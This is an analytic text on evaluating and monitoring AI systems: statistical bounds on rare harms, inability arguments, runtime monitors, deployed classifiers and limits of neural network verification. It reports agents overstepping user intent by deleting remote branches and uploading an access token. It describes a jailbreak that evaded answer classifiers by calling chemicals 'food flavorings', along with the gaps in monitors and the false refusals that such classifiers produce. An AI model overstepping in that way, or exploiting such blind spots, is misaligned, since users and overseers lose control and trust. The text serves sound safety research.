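A run of 520 clean answers is strong evidence that a model's rate of risky answers is below 1%, but little evidence that it is below 0.1%, because a model with a 0.1% rate would still produce such a run 59% of the time.

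The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator needs the odds to shift by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean answers at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" as the most that a single result can shift the odds, given a limited testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds by less than a factor of two if the risky rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that, for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

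Comparing p with half of p makes the hypotheses hard to tell apart. If the safer hypothesis were that the model never gives a harmful answer, 520 clean answers would shift the odds by a factor of 1.7 instead of 1.3 at a risky rate of 0.1%. That is still weak evidence, so the conclusion about rare harms does not depend much on the choice of safer hypothesis.

Kaur also finds that, at a rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one harmful answer. Both results favour the safer of the two hypotheses, which predict about five and about three harmful answers, but the clean result favours it more strongly. If the question is whether the model can produce the harmful answer at all, Kaur points out that one reproduced failure is nearly conclusive, while a clean result provides almost no evidence.

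### Are the trials independent and representative?

Benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so 520 prompts carry less information than 520 independent trials. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones and the upper bound rises from 0.58% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

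The same problem arises when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts from its 2023 model Claude 2 and reported that, for four prompts, the model gave an answer rated more harmful than a fixed refusal used for comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were rated more harmful than the refusal. Kaur notes that the rate per answer, which is what users experience, therefore cannot be calculated.

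Even a million independent trials would not measure how a model responds to prompts unlike those in the test. If a model gives harmful answers only in Welsh and every test prompt is in English, the test will find no harmful answers, even if the model responds harmfully to every Welsh prompt. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 to 0.19 with one another but less than 0.06 with the real requests. Most of the real requests were ordinary, however, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

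Attackers are a more serious problem because they search for a prompt that works and then reuse it, rather than drawing prompts at random. A model can have an average failure rate far below 0.58% and still fail every time for someone who has found the right wording. For deliberate misuse, the worst prompt matters more than the average one, and the 3/n rule does not bound the failure rate on that prompt.

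### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues introduced a way to estimate how likely the worst prompt is to produce a particular harmful answer. They estimate this probability for each prompt they test, even if it is one in a billion, instead of recording whether each answer is harmful. They then extrapolate from how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts.

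Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁹ probability of producing a harmful response, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. Jones and colleagues found a pattern in which each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same fraction, here two thirds. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 10⁻⁴, and the worst of 100,000 about 0.2%. A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced no harmful responses, but the forecast suggests that wider use could produce them. In their experiments, such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

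Kaur's ceiling does not apply here, because it assumes each trial gives only a yes or a no. Probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion would both usually give a "no" in a single trial, but the first is a much more serious warning.

However, the forecast can be too high or too low, so it is not an upper bound. It assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and that the trend continues. A new kind of attack breaks the first assumption. In the later tests of GPT-6 Astra, the rate of attacks differed by a factor of 30 depending on whether the instructions prohibited internet access, so a forecast from the runs with the prohibition could badly underestimate the danger in the runs without it.

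### Ruling a capability out

A developer who wants to release a model without special safeguards needs an upper bound on its capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's method. Its staff define a level of capability at which misuse could occur, translate that level into a test score, and argue that a model scoring lower needs no safeguards against that misuse. Developers call this an inability argument, and may combine it with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe.

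Evaluators can support the argument by testing a step that is necessary for the harm and easier than the whole attack. If every route to the harm requires step S and the model cannot do S, it cannot cause the harm. Every model that can carry out the attack can do S, but probably so can some models that cannot carry it out, so the test over-approximates the set of dangerous models. A model that can do S may therefore be harmless, in which case flagging it as dangerous is a false alarm.

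The logic is valid, but its premises can be false. Whether a step is necessary depends on the attacker. Gekker and colleagues use the example of a software developer who attacks the power plant where they work. An outsider would have to research the target first, but an employee already knows it, so a model's failure at such research would not rule out this attack. A person might also do the one step that the model can't do.

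It is not obvious which tasks are easier for a model. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the "Medium" challenges but 39% of the "Hard" ones, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15% and 17%. A developer therefore could not have safely inferred from a model's failure on a "Medium" challenge that it could not solve a "Hard" one. Strong models also now pass many of the easier tests, so those tests can no longer rule anything out for them.

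The failure at step S must also be a real inability, not a failure of elicitation. Shah and colleagues note that outsiders may put in much more effort than the developer's own testers, so they call it naive to argue that outsiders cannot cause harm because the testers could not. When they test safeguards, they compensate by giving testers advantages that attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. If the testers' methods were at least as good as every method in E, the testers' best score would be an upper bound on C.

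Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. This is better evidence about the risk of releasing the weights than a test of the unmodified model. But the result is an upper bound on what gpt-oss can do only if nobody ever finds a better way to train it, and OpenAI can't recall the weights if someone does.

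Kaur suggests measuring how often a testing method misses a dangerous capability by trying it on reference models known to have the capability and on others known to lack it. Suppose a team of experts gets a dangerous result from 90% of the capable models and wrongly reports one from 10% of the others. If the team then gets no dangerous result from a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response. The experts' whole campaign counts as one trial because each prompt depends on the last.

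The false alarm rate matters as much as the hit rate. If the team reported a dangerous result from 85% of the harmless models, a single failure to get a dangerous result would lower the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur writes that almost no developers report how their methods perform on a reference model. Even if they did, the new model's capability might be harder to bring out than the reference model's.

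### Safety margins

A developer can also leave room for error by setting an alarm below the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of tasks, and better elicitation could multiply its score by 1.4. A measured score of 43% could then mean a true capability of 60%, so the alarm has to be set at 43% or lower. The alarm should be set lower still if the developer plans to keep training the model before the next test.

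In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic planned to test its models each time their effective training compute had grown fourfold, and to set the warning threshold so that a model reaching it would still need a sixfold increase in effective compute to develop the dangerous capabilities.

A margin can be too small if the estimate behind it is too low. The 40% gain in the example comes from one experiment, and other researchers may achieve more. Capabilities can also jump between one model and the next. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of Irregular's "Easy" challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 63%. On Zero Energy, success went from no runs to every completed run. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities do not jump when computation and research effort grow gradually, but they do not limit how fast capabilities can grow in calendar time. Under that assumption, developers can address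 jumps between models by testing during training instead of waiting for the finished model.

A company also has to define the dangerous level clearly enough to measure a margin from it. Otherwise it can't show that its evaluations will give warning before a model reaches that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

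### Acting when nobody can rule it out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic added them because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had reached the capability level at which company policy required them. It had not established that the model had reached that level. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution against biological misuse of ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

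In both cases the developer treated an unknown verdict as "unsafe". This avoids wrongly inferring "there is no danger" from "we found no danger", and it does not require a perfect test. Sometimes the suspicion is soon confirmed. According to Security Arsenal, a security company, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it "couldn't rule out" that a coming model had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, and later confirmed that Astra had.

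Some of the burden falls on legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the safeguards block. A developer also has to decide how much evidence is enough to rule out a capability. If the standard is too strict, every new model fails it and the evaluations stop influencing decisions. If it is too loose, the developer is again trusting a search that found nothing. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies keep this kind of discretion by attaching phrases such as "may consider" to major steps like pausing development, so outsiders often can't tell in advance what a company will do when its tests are inconclusive.

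## Monitoring a system while it runs

Developers can also watch a system in use and step in when something goes wrong. A monitor is a program that follows each run of a system, such as a chatbot conversation or a drone flight, and raises an alarm on some runs. It checks only runs that happen. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart point out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that monitoring therefore suits systems whose possible behavior nobody has modeled, and that checking one run usually takes far less computation than checking every possible run.

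Let V be the set of runs that contain a violation, and F the set of runs that the monitor flags. The monitor has no misses exactly when V ⊆ F, which means that F over-approximates V. It has no false alarms exactly when F ⊆ V, which means that F under-approximates V. A monitor avoids both errors only if F = V, and often no monitor can achieve this.

### Runs that look the same

Suppose a chemistry student and a poisoner ask a chatbot the same question and get the same answer, but only the poisoner goes on to hurt someone. A monitor that reads only the text treats both conversations the same way, so it either raises a false alarm about the student or misses the poisoner.

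In general, let o(r) be the part of run r that reaches the monitor, and suppose o(r) = o(r′), where r is harmful and r′ is harmless. The monitor decides using only o, so it flags both runs or neither, and is wrong about one of them. This is true however the monitor works, so better training or more computation can't help. Randomizing the decision can't help either. If the monitor flags this observation with probability q, it misses r with probability 1 − q and wrongly flags r′ with probability q, and these probabilities add up to 1. The designer can choose how to divide the error between misses and false alarms, but can remove it only by giving the monitor information that distinguishes the two runs.

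Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with systems that normally output p at every step and may suffer one hidden error:

- If the output always changes to r two steps after an error, a monitor can detect every error after a short delay.
- If the output is blank at the moment of the error, a monitor can detect it at once.
- If the output is p forever, with or without an error, no monitor can detect errors without also flagging healthy runs.
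- If the output changes to r eventually, but after any number of steps, a monitor can detect every error but nobody can promise by when. Until the change, the faulty run looks healthy.

According to *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015), a fault detector that makes full use of an accurate model of the system is uncertain only when two possible runs produce the same observations and only one of them has the fault.

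A monitor can read an AI agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, but the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this reasoning reveals less than it used to.

### What a finite run can show

Even a monitor that receives everything has only the run so far. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard account of what this rules out. They treat a property as a set of infinite runs and define two classes:

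- In a safety property, every run that breaks the property does so at some identifiable step, after which no continuation can repair it. "The agent never deletes a backup" is an example.
- In a liveness property, every finite run still has some continuation that satisfies the property. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is an example.

If an agent deletes a backup, a monitor can prove that the agent has broken the rule against deleting backups. It can't prove that the agent will always keep this rule, because the agent may delete a backup at the next step. The monitor can prove neither a violation nor permanent compliance for the rule that every request must eventually be answered, since a late answer may still arrive and a new request may go unanswered.

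Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a rule might require a program to finish initialising before it starts any threads (parts that run in parallel). Its safety part is that no thread starts before initialisation finishes, and its liveness part is that initialisation eventually finishes.

The proof takes any property P and lets S be the smallest safety property that contains it. Let L contain every run except those that are in S but not in P. Then S ∩ L = P, and it remains to show that L is a liveness property. If it were not, some finite run would have no continuation in L, so all its continuations would be in S but not in P. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of S.

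S is an over-approximation of P, and a monitor can prove a violation of P only when the run is outside S, because only those runs reach a step after which no continuation can satisfy P. A monitor that flags only proven violations will therefore never flag a run that is inside S but violates P.

Bauer and colleagues therefore give monitors three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every continuation of the run so far satisfies the property, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In the initialisation example, the verdict becomes "false" if a thread starts first and "true" if initialisation finishes first. Bauer and colleagues call a run "ugly" if no continuation can ever lead to a verdict of "true" or "false". They built monitors for 97 formulas from a survey of real specifications, and 43 of the monitors could only return "inconclusive".

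A long period without a verdict can mislead, even when a verdict is always possible. Suppose an agent must either only read files forever, or read and write files until a person reviews its work. The monitor can report success after a review, or a violation if the agent deletes a file before one. An agent that writes forever without a review also breaks the rule, but its monitor stays at "inconclusive" forever, as it does for an agent that obeys by only reading. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) therefore treats monitorability as a spectrum, from monitors that reach a verdict on some runs to monitors that identify every violation and every success.

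Engineers can often avoid the problem by adding a deadline. "Every request gets an answer within ten seconds" is a safety property, so a monitor can detect every breach. They can also give the monitor a model of the system, though verdicts that rely on the model are reliable only if it is accurate. In a system Bollig describes, one signal guarantees that no error will follow, so a monitor that receives it can confirm "no error ever occurs" after finitely many steps.

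### Enclosing normal behaviour

Formulas don't help when nobody can write the property down. A classifier trained on cats and dogs will label a picture of a horse as one or the other, and there is no formula for "unlike anything in the training data". Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build a monitor from the network's own activations instead:

1. They run the trained network on its training pictures and record the activations in one or more layers near the output.
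2. For each label, they sort the recorded activations into clusters and draw the smallest box around each cluster.
3. In use, when the network answers "cat", the monitor checks whether the activations lie in one of the boxes for cats. If they don't, it raises a warning.

In a small example from the paper, the first activation for one label ranges from 0 to 0.04, and the second ranges from 0.27 to 0.39. A new input with activations 0.03 and 0.35 passes, while one with 0.2 and 0.35 triggers a warning.

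The boxes contain all the activations used to build them, so the monitor never rejects those training inputs. The activations of an ordinary new picture can still fall just outside the boxes, which causes a false alarm. Enlarging the boxes can prevent this. Henzinger and colleagues tested a network trained on five of the ten handwritten digits, with the other five as unknown inputs, and found that enlarging the boxes by 9% removed the false alarms.

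However, the monitor flags whatever falls outside the boxes, so enlarging a box can only shrink the region it flags. Some unknown digits that used to fall outside may now fall inside. Over-approximating normal behaviour therefore under-approximates dangerous behaviour. If the boxes contain all normal behaviour, everything flagged is abnormal, but some abnormal behaviour may go unflagged.

A designer can sometimes reduce both errors by using more information. Octagons fit the data more tightly than boxes, but monitoring four layers with boxes caught more unknown digits than monitoring one layer with octagons. It also raised fewer false alarms and took 2 seconds instead of 121. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also chose boxes after a preliminary look at zonotopes and other shapes, partly because the designer needs to control how coarse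 the enclosure is.

Such a monitor detects unfamiliarity, which only roughly indicates danger. It may flag an unusual photograph that is harmless, and it can miss a serious mistake on a picture whose activations look ordinary.

### Switching to a safe controller

Engineers who control aircraft and robots often under-approximate the set of safe states. They include only the states they can prove safe and treat all others as dangerous. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the usual design. An advanced controller, perhaps a neural network, performs well, but nobody can verify that it is safe. A simpler baseline controller has a proof of safety, and a decision module chooses between the two.

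The proof relies on a set of recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe forever. The states outside this set include every state in the backward reachable tube, and usually some others. The module must act before the system leaves the recoverable set, so it shrinks the set by the greatest distance the system could move before the next check. Suppose the car that needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second can go no faster than that. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel 2 metres between checks, so the module must start braking when the wall is 42 metres away or less.

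If the model of the car is right, this design has no misses, but it does have false alarms, in which the baseline controller takes over when the advanced one would have done no harm. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives one reason. A common method stores the recoverable states as a single ellipsoid computed in advance, which makes each check fast but fits nonlinear systems badly. For example, the largest circle inside a square covers 79% of it, but the largest ball inside a six-dimensional cube covers only 8%.

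*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. Other designs don't need a verified backup controller, because they simulate the backup during the flight and keep the most recent trajectory that proved safe, so the aircraft can revert to it at any time.

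*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. A shield can either restrict the agent to safe actions before it chooses, or replace unsafe actions after it chooses. Both versions use the designers' abstract model of the environment to determine which actions are safe, so the safety guarantee may not hold where that model is wrong.

A chatbot already has a backup action, refusing, but its developers don't have a recoverable set because nobody can describe the conversations in which a harmful answer is impossible. They instead train classifiers to estimate harm, and these can overestimate or underestimate it.

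### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, ten of them harmful. A classifier detects 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9,999.9 | 989,990.1 | 999,990 |

About 10 true alerts arrive with 10,000 false ones, so only one alert in a thousand is real. In general, if a share π of conversations is harmful, d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

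πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The classifier is still informative, since an alert raises the chance that a given conversation was harmful about a hundredfold, from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. The chance remains small because harm is so rare.

Better detection would barely change this, because even perfect detection would add only 0.1 true alerts. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. Whether 10,000 false alerts are tolerable depends on what follows an alert. A second program can easily check them all, but a team of human reviewers might be overwhelmed. Automatic refusals would turn away 10,000 people with legitimate questions.

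### Error rates of deployed safeguards

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers try to detect as many of these attempts as possible within a limit on false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, for the first version, they chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) while adding at most 0.5 percentage points to the false refusal rate on one set of ordinary conversations. The limits for two other sets were looser. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is about 19 more refusals.

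*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor. Earlier versions used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Attackers evaded the second by having the model call the chemicals "food flavorings", so that a dangerous answer looked harmless on its own. As the argument about identical runs implies, the remedy is a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, which can tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one.

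The researchers paid people to try to make each version answer eight questions about such weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
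| One classifier for both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first stage, better second stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on only one discovery. If the final version were exactly as weak as the version in the first row, and attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance that attackers would find at most one vulnerability. The reduction in computation is clearer. The final version uses about 3.5% as much computation as the version in the first row, because a linear probe, a classifier that reads the model's own activations and takes very little computation, screens all traffic and passes only 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

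Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025 by running the final version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The rate includes correct refusals, so at most 0.05% of traffic would be wrongly refused. In the example with ten harmful conversations in a million, that rate would mean 500 refusals, at least 490 of them mistaken.

The table doesn't give the classifier's miss rate, because most attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe let roughly 1.4% succeed, but saved attacks don't adapt to a new defence. Experts working outside the paid programme found jailbreaks for the two-stage version that worked across the whole set of questions, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

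A single average can also hide a weakness on one kind of traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on probes for Google's models, reports false alarms separately for four kinds of harmless traffic and misses for four kinds of attack. The test also covers long conversations and existing jailbreaks, which the probe's designers kept out of its training data.

Misses are more common among classifiers that judge an agent's actions. Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks each action. Anthropic built it partly because its models had sometimes gone beyond what the user intended, for instance by deleting remote branches of a code repository or uploading an engineer's access token. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode would be the default for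 most individual and team plans.

The company's test results, as gu-log (2026) relays them, show what a second stage does:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can clear false alarms but can't catch what the first missed. It can also clear true alarms by mistake, which is why misses rise. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real examples, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%.

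A 17% miss rate looks better when compared with the alternative, a person who approves each action. Hyrax reports a later Anthropic test with 1,053 dangerous commands, in which human testers caught 13.6% and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Almost every prompt a user sees is for a harmless action, and people who keep approving harmless actions stop reading the prompts.

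BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test that gave very different figures. Its tasks were deliberately ambiguous, such as cleaning up old branches or cancelling jobs. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed (20%). Another AI model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and reasonable people might dispute some of the labels. Even so, the test is a reason not to count on a miss rate of 17% when instructions are often vague.

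### Fixing one error rate in advance

Conformal prediction lets a designer choose a miss rate and set the alarm threshold to meet it, even with few examples of danger. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) examines whether 30 dangerous examples are enough to guarantee a miss rate of 5%. If a fixed alarm catches all 30, the 3/n rule lets us conclude with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 10%.

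The conformal method gives every situation a danger score and sounds the alarm when the score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is the lowest score among the 30 examples, the alarm misses a new dangerous situation only when it scores lower than all of them. Suppose the new situation and the 30 examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Then each of the 31 is equally likely to have the lowest score, and the chance of a miss is at most 1/31, or 3.2%. With n examples and the k-th lowest score as the threshold, the chance is at most

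k / (n + 1)

So 199 examples and the tenth-lowest score give 5%.

This doesn't contradict the 3/n rule, because the conformal guarantee is an average over both the new situation and the examples the designer might have collected. An unlucky set of 30 examples gives a threshold that is too high. If no two scores are ever equal, the alarm's long-run miss rate is above 5% for about one set in five (0.95³⁰ = 0.21). The paper notes that the guarantee may be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet of vehicles than to others. One reason is that an unlucky threshold used in every vehicle causes extra misses across the whole fleet.

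The method does not limit the false alarm rate. If the danger score were pure noise, the threshold set from 30 examples would trigger the alarm about 97% of the time, in safe and dangerous situations alike. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) tested a monitor meant to warn a quarter of a second before an aircraft exceeds a limit on sideways load. The measured miss rate stayed below the chosen bound, as the theory predicts, but the monitor separated safe flights from unsafe ones better with a score based on the predicted load than with one based on the current load.

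Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for a test aircraft that flies similar manoeuvres under similar conditions. It fails when conditions change, such as when a company calibrates an alarm in summer and uses it on icy roads. It also fails when someone searches for situations that score low, as a jailbreaker does. If a developer calibrated a classifier on last year's jailbreaks, the guarantee would cover only jailbreaks of the same kind.

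Developers can set the false alarm rate in advance much more easily than the miss rate, because they have millions of conversations with ordinary users, who don't try to trigger false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues do something close to this when they set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. They have to estimate the misses by paying people to attack the system.

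## When a conservative bound says nothing

A developer who distrusts an estimated miss rate might ask for a guarantee instead. But a valid proof can produce a useless guarantee, such as that the classifier misses at most 100% of attacks. That bound holds for any classifier, so it gives the developer no reason to deploy this one.

A bound is vacuous if it follows from what people already knew. A proof that shows only that a probability is at most 1, or that an accuracy is at least 0, adds nothing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the example of an upper bound above 100% on a classifier's error. Such bounds arise because analysts add and multiply worst cases, and the result can easily exceed 1.

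### Vacuous, too loose or good enough

How tight a bound needs to be depends on the decision, so even a bound that isn't vacuous may be too loose. An upper bound on a risk is vacuous if it is at or above the trivial bound (1 for a probability), and good enough if it is at or below the highest acceptable risk. If it falls between the two, a better upper bound could lower it by at most its distance from the best lower bound, which may come from an attack, for example.

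*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) bounds the share of handwritten digits that small networks get wrong when an attacker may change each pixel slightly. The table applies a 20% limit to three of the paper's results, all for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units.

| Training, and largest change per pixel | Error on unaltered digits | Lower bound from PGD attack | Upper bound from linear relaxation | Verdict at a limit of 20% |
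|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 97.95% | Fails |
| Adversarial, 0.05 | 1.62% | 6.06% | 23.29% | Undecided |
| Certified, 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 17.24% | Passes |

The bound of 97.95% is nearly vacuous, since it proves only that the network classifies about one digit in fifty correctly under every allowed change. Tightening it would be pointless, because the attack has already shown that the network fails. More work does help for the adversarially trained network, where an exact solver with a one-hour time limit lowered the upper bound to 11.38%, which passes. The bound of 17.24% is also loose, since the exact figure is 14.45%, but this matters only to someone whose limit lies between the two.

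### Four sources of slack

An analysis often loses precision by treating dependent quantities as independent. Suppose a model must choose one of ten answers, and a verifier computes an upper bound of 0.3 on the probability of each. The ten bounds add up to 3, although the probabilities always add up to 1. Interval arithmetic has the same problem when it treats x and x² as independent. Salman and colleagues point out that linear relaxations also have it within each layer, because they bound each unit's input separately and so allow combinations of inputs that never occur together.

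Slack also multiplies across the steps of an analysis. If each step makes the bound 10% larger than necessary, after 100 steps the bound is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times too large. A true failure probability of one in 10,000 becomes a bound of 138%. At 1% per step the factor is only 2.7, so a modest improvement in each step can make the final bound useful. The wrapping effect is an extreme case of this growth. In the spacecraft docking benchmark, an enclosure only 2% too large would have made the proof fail.

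Sometimes the bound is high because the analysis covers situations that never arise. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, and 360 metres to stop from its top speed of 60 metres per second. A bound that covers every speed the car can reach is therefore 360 metres, which is too high to be useful for planning if the car stays in town. The bound is exact for the speeds it covers, so a better verifier can't lower it. Assuming a lower maximum speed would reduce the bound, but the new bound holds only if something, such as a speed limiter, keeps the car from exceeding that speed.

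Finally, many proofs use a union bound, which limits the chance that at least one of several bad events happens by adding up their probabilities. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to each request with probability 0.2%, the union bound for 1,000 requests is 200%. The true chance is about 86% if the requests are independent, and 0.2% if a single hidden fault makes either all the answers harmful or none of them. The union bound holds in both cases because it doesn't depend on how the events are related. It works well when the events are rare enough. With a probability of one in a million per request, the bound for 1,000 requests is 0.1%, which is almost exactly the true chance if the requests are independent.

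### The convex relaxation barrier

Some slack remains however long a verifier runs. A linear relaxation replaces the graph of each ReLU with a triangle around it, and researchers spent years looking for faster and tighter ways to compute bounds this way. Salman and colleagues proved that a large family of these methods cannot give a tighter bound than the exact solution of the triangle relaxation. The family includes methods that look quite different because they solve the dual problem.

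They then computed that exact solution, using 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time, but it was only slightly better than the result of a fast approximate method. In tests on ten handwritten digits, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest change per pixel at which PGD found an error was 1.5 to 5 times the largest change that the network provably tolerates. Weak attacks could explain part of such a gap, but the relaxation causes much of it in at least some cases, as the exact solver's 11.38% against 23.29% shows.

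The barrier applies only to methods that relax each unit's output as a function of a single number, the weighted sum of its inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids it by relating each unit's output to all of its separate inputs, and its fast algorithm does better than any method subject to the barrier could. Branch and bound also avoids the barrier, by splitting the problem.

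Interval arithmetic has stricter limits. Suppose a network must give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive one at 0. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, does this and gives the right sign for every input less than 1 away from one of these points. But on the range [−r, r], interval arithmetic returns [1 − 2r, 1], so it proves the sign around 0 only for r below 0.5.

Another network might do better, but no ReLU network of any size or shape does better all the way to 1. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved this in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. A network that is right over the full distance must output 0 at both −1 and 1. They show that interval arithmetic then returns a range containing 0 for some interval strictly between those points, even though the true output there is always positive.

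Mirman and colleagues offer this to explain why provably robust classifiers lag behind ordinary ones. It can be only part of the explanation, because the theorem rules out only proofs that reach the full distance. Earlier work they cite shows that, for some deep networks, interval arithmetic can prove robustness over distances arbitrarily close to the full one. The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. For nine evenly spaced points with alternating labels, no such network allows interval arithmetic to prove robustness over even half the full distance. For 25 points, none allows a proof over even a tenth of it, although a network that is robust over the full distance exists.

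Multi-neuron relaxations, which treat several units together, are exact for some functions where the triangle relaxation is not. For example, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is the larger of x₁ and x₂. If both lie between 0 and 1, so does the result, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. A fairly weak multi-neuron relaxation gives the exact bound of 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) also proves that every continuous piecewise-linear function of one variable can be written as a single-layer network for which multi-neuron relaxations are exact.

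Multi-neuron convex relaxations also have limited precision. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) give a small example in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. The first half of a network outputs pairs (u₁, u₂), which include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The second half computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair that occurs. A convex relaxation must contain the midpoint of any two points it contains, so it includes (1, 1), where the function is 0. Its lower bound is therefore at most 0 instead of 1, however many units it treats together within a layer. Multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes the error arbitrarily large.

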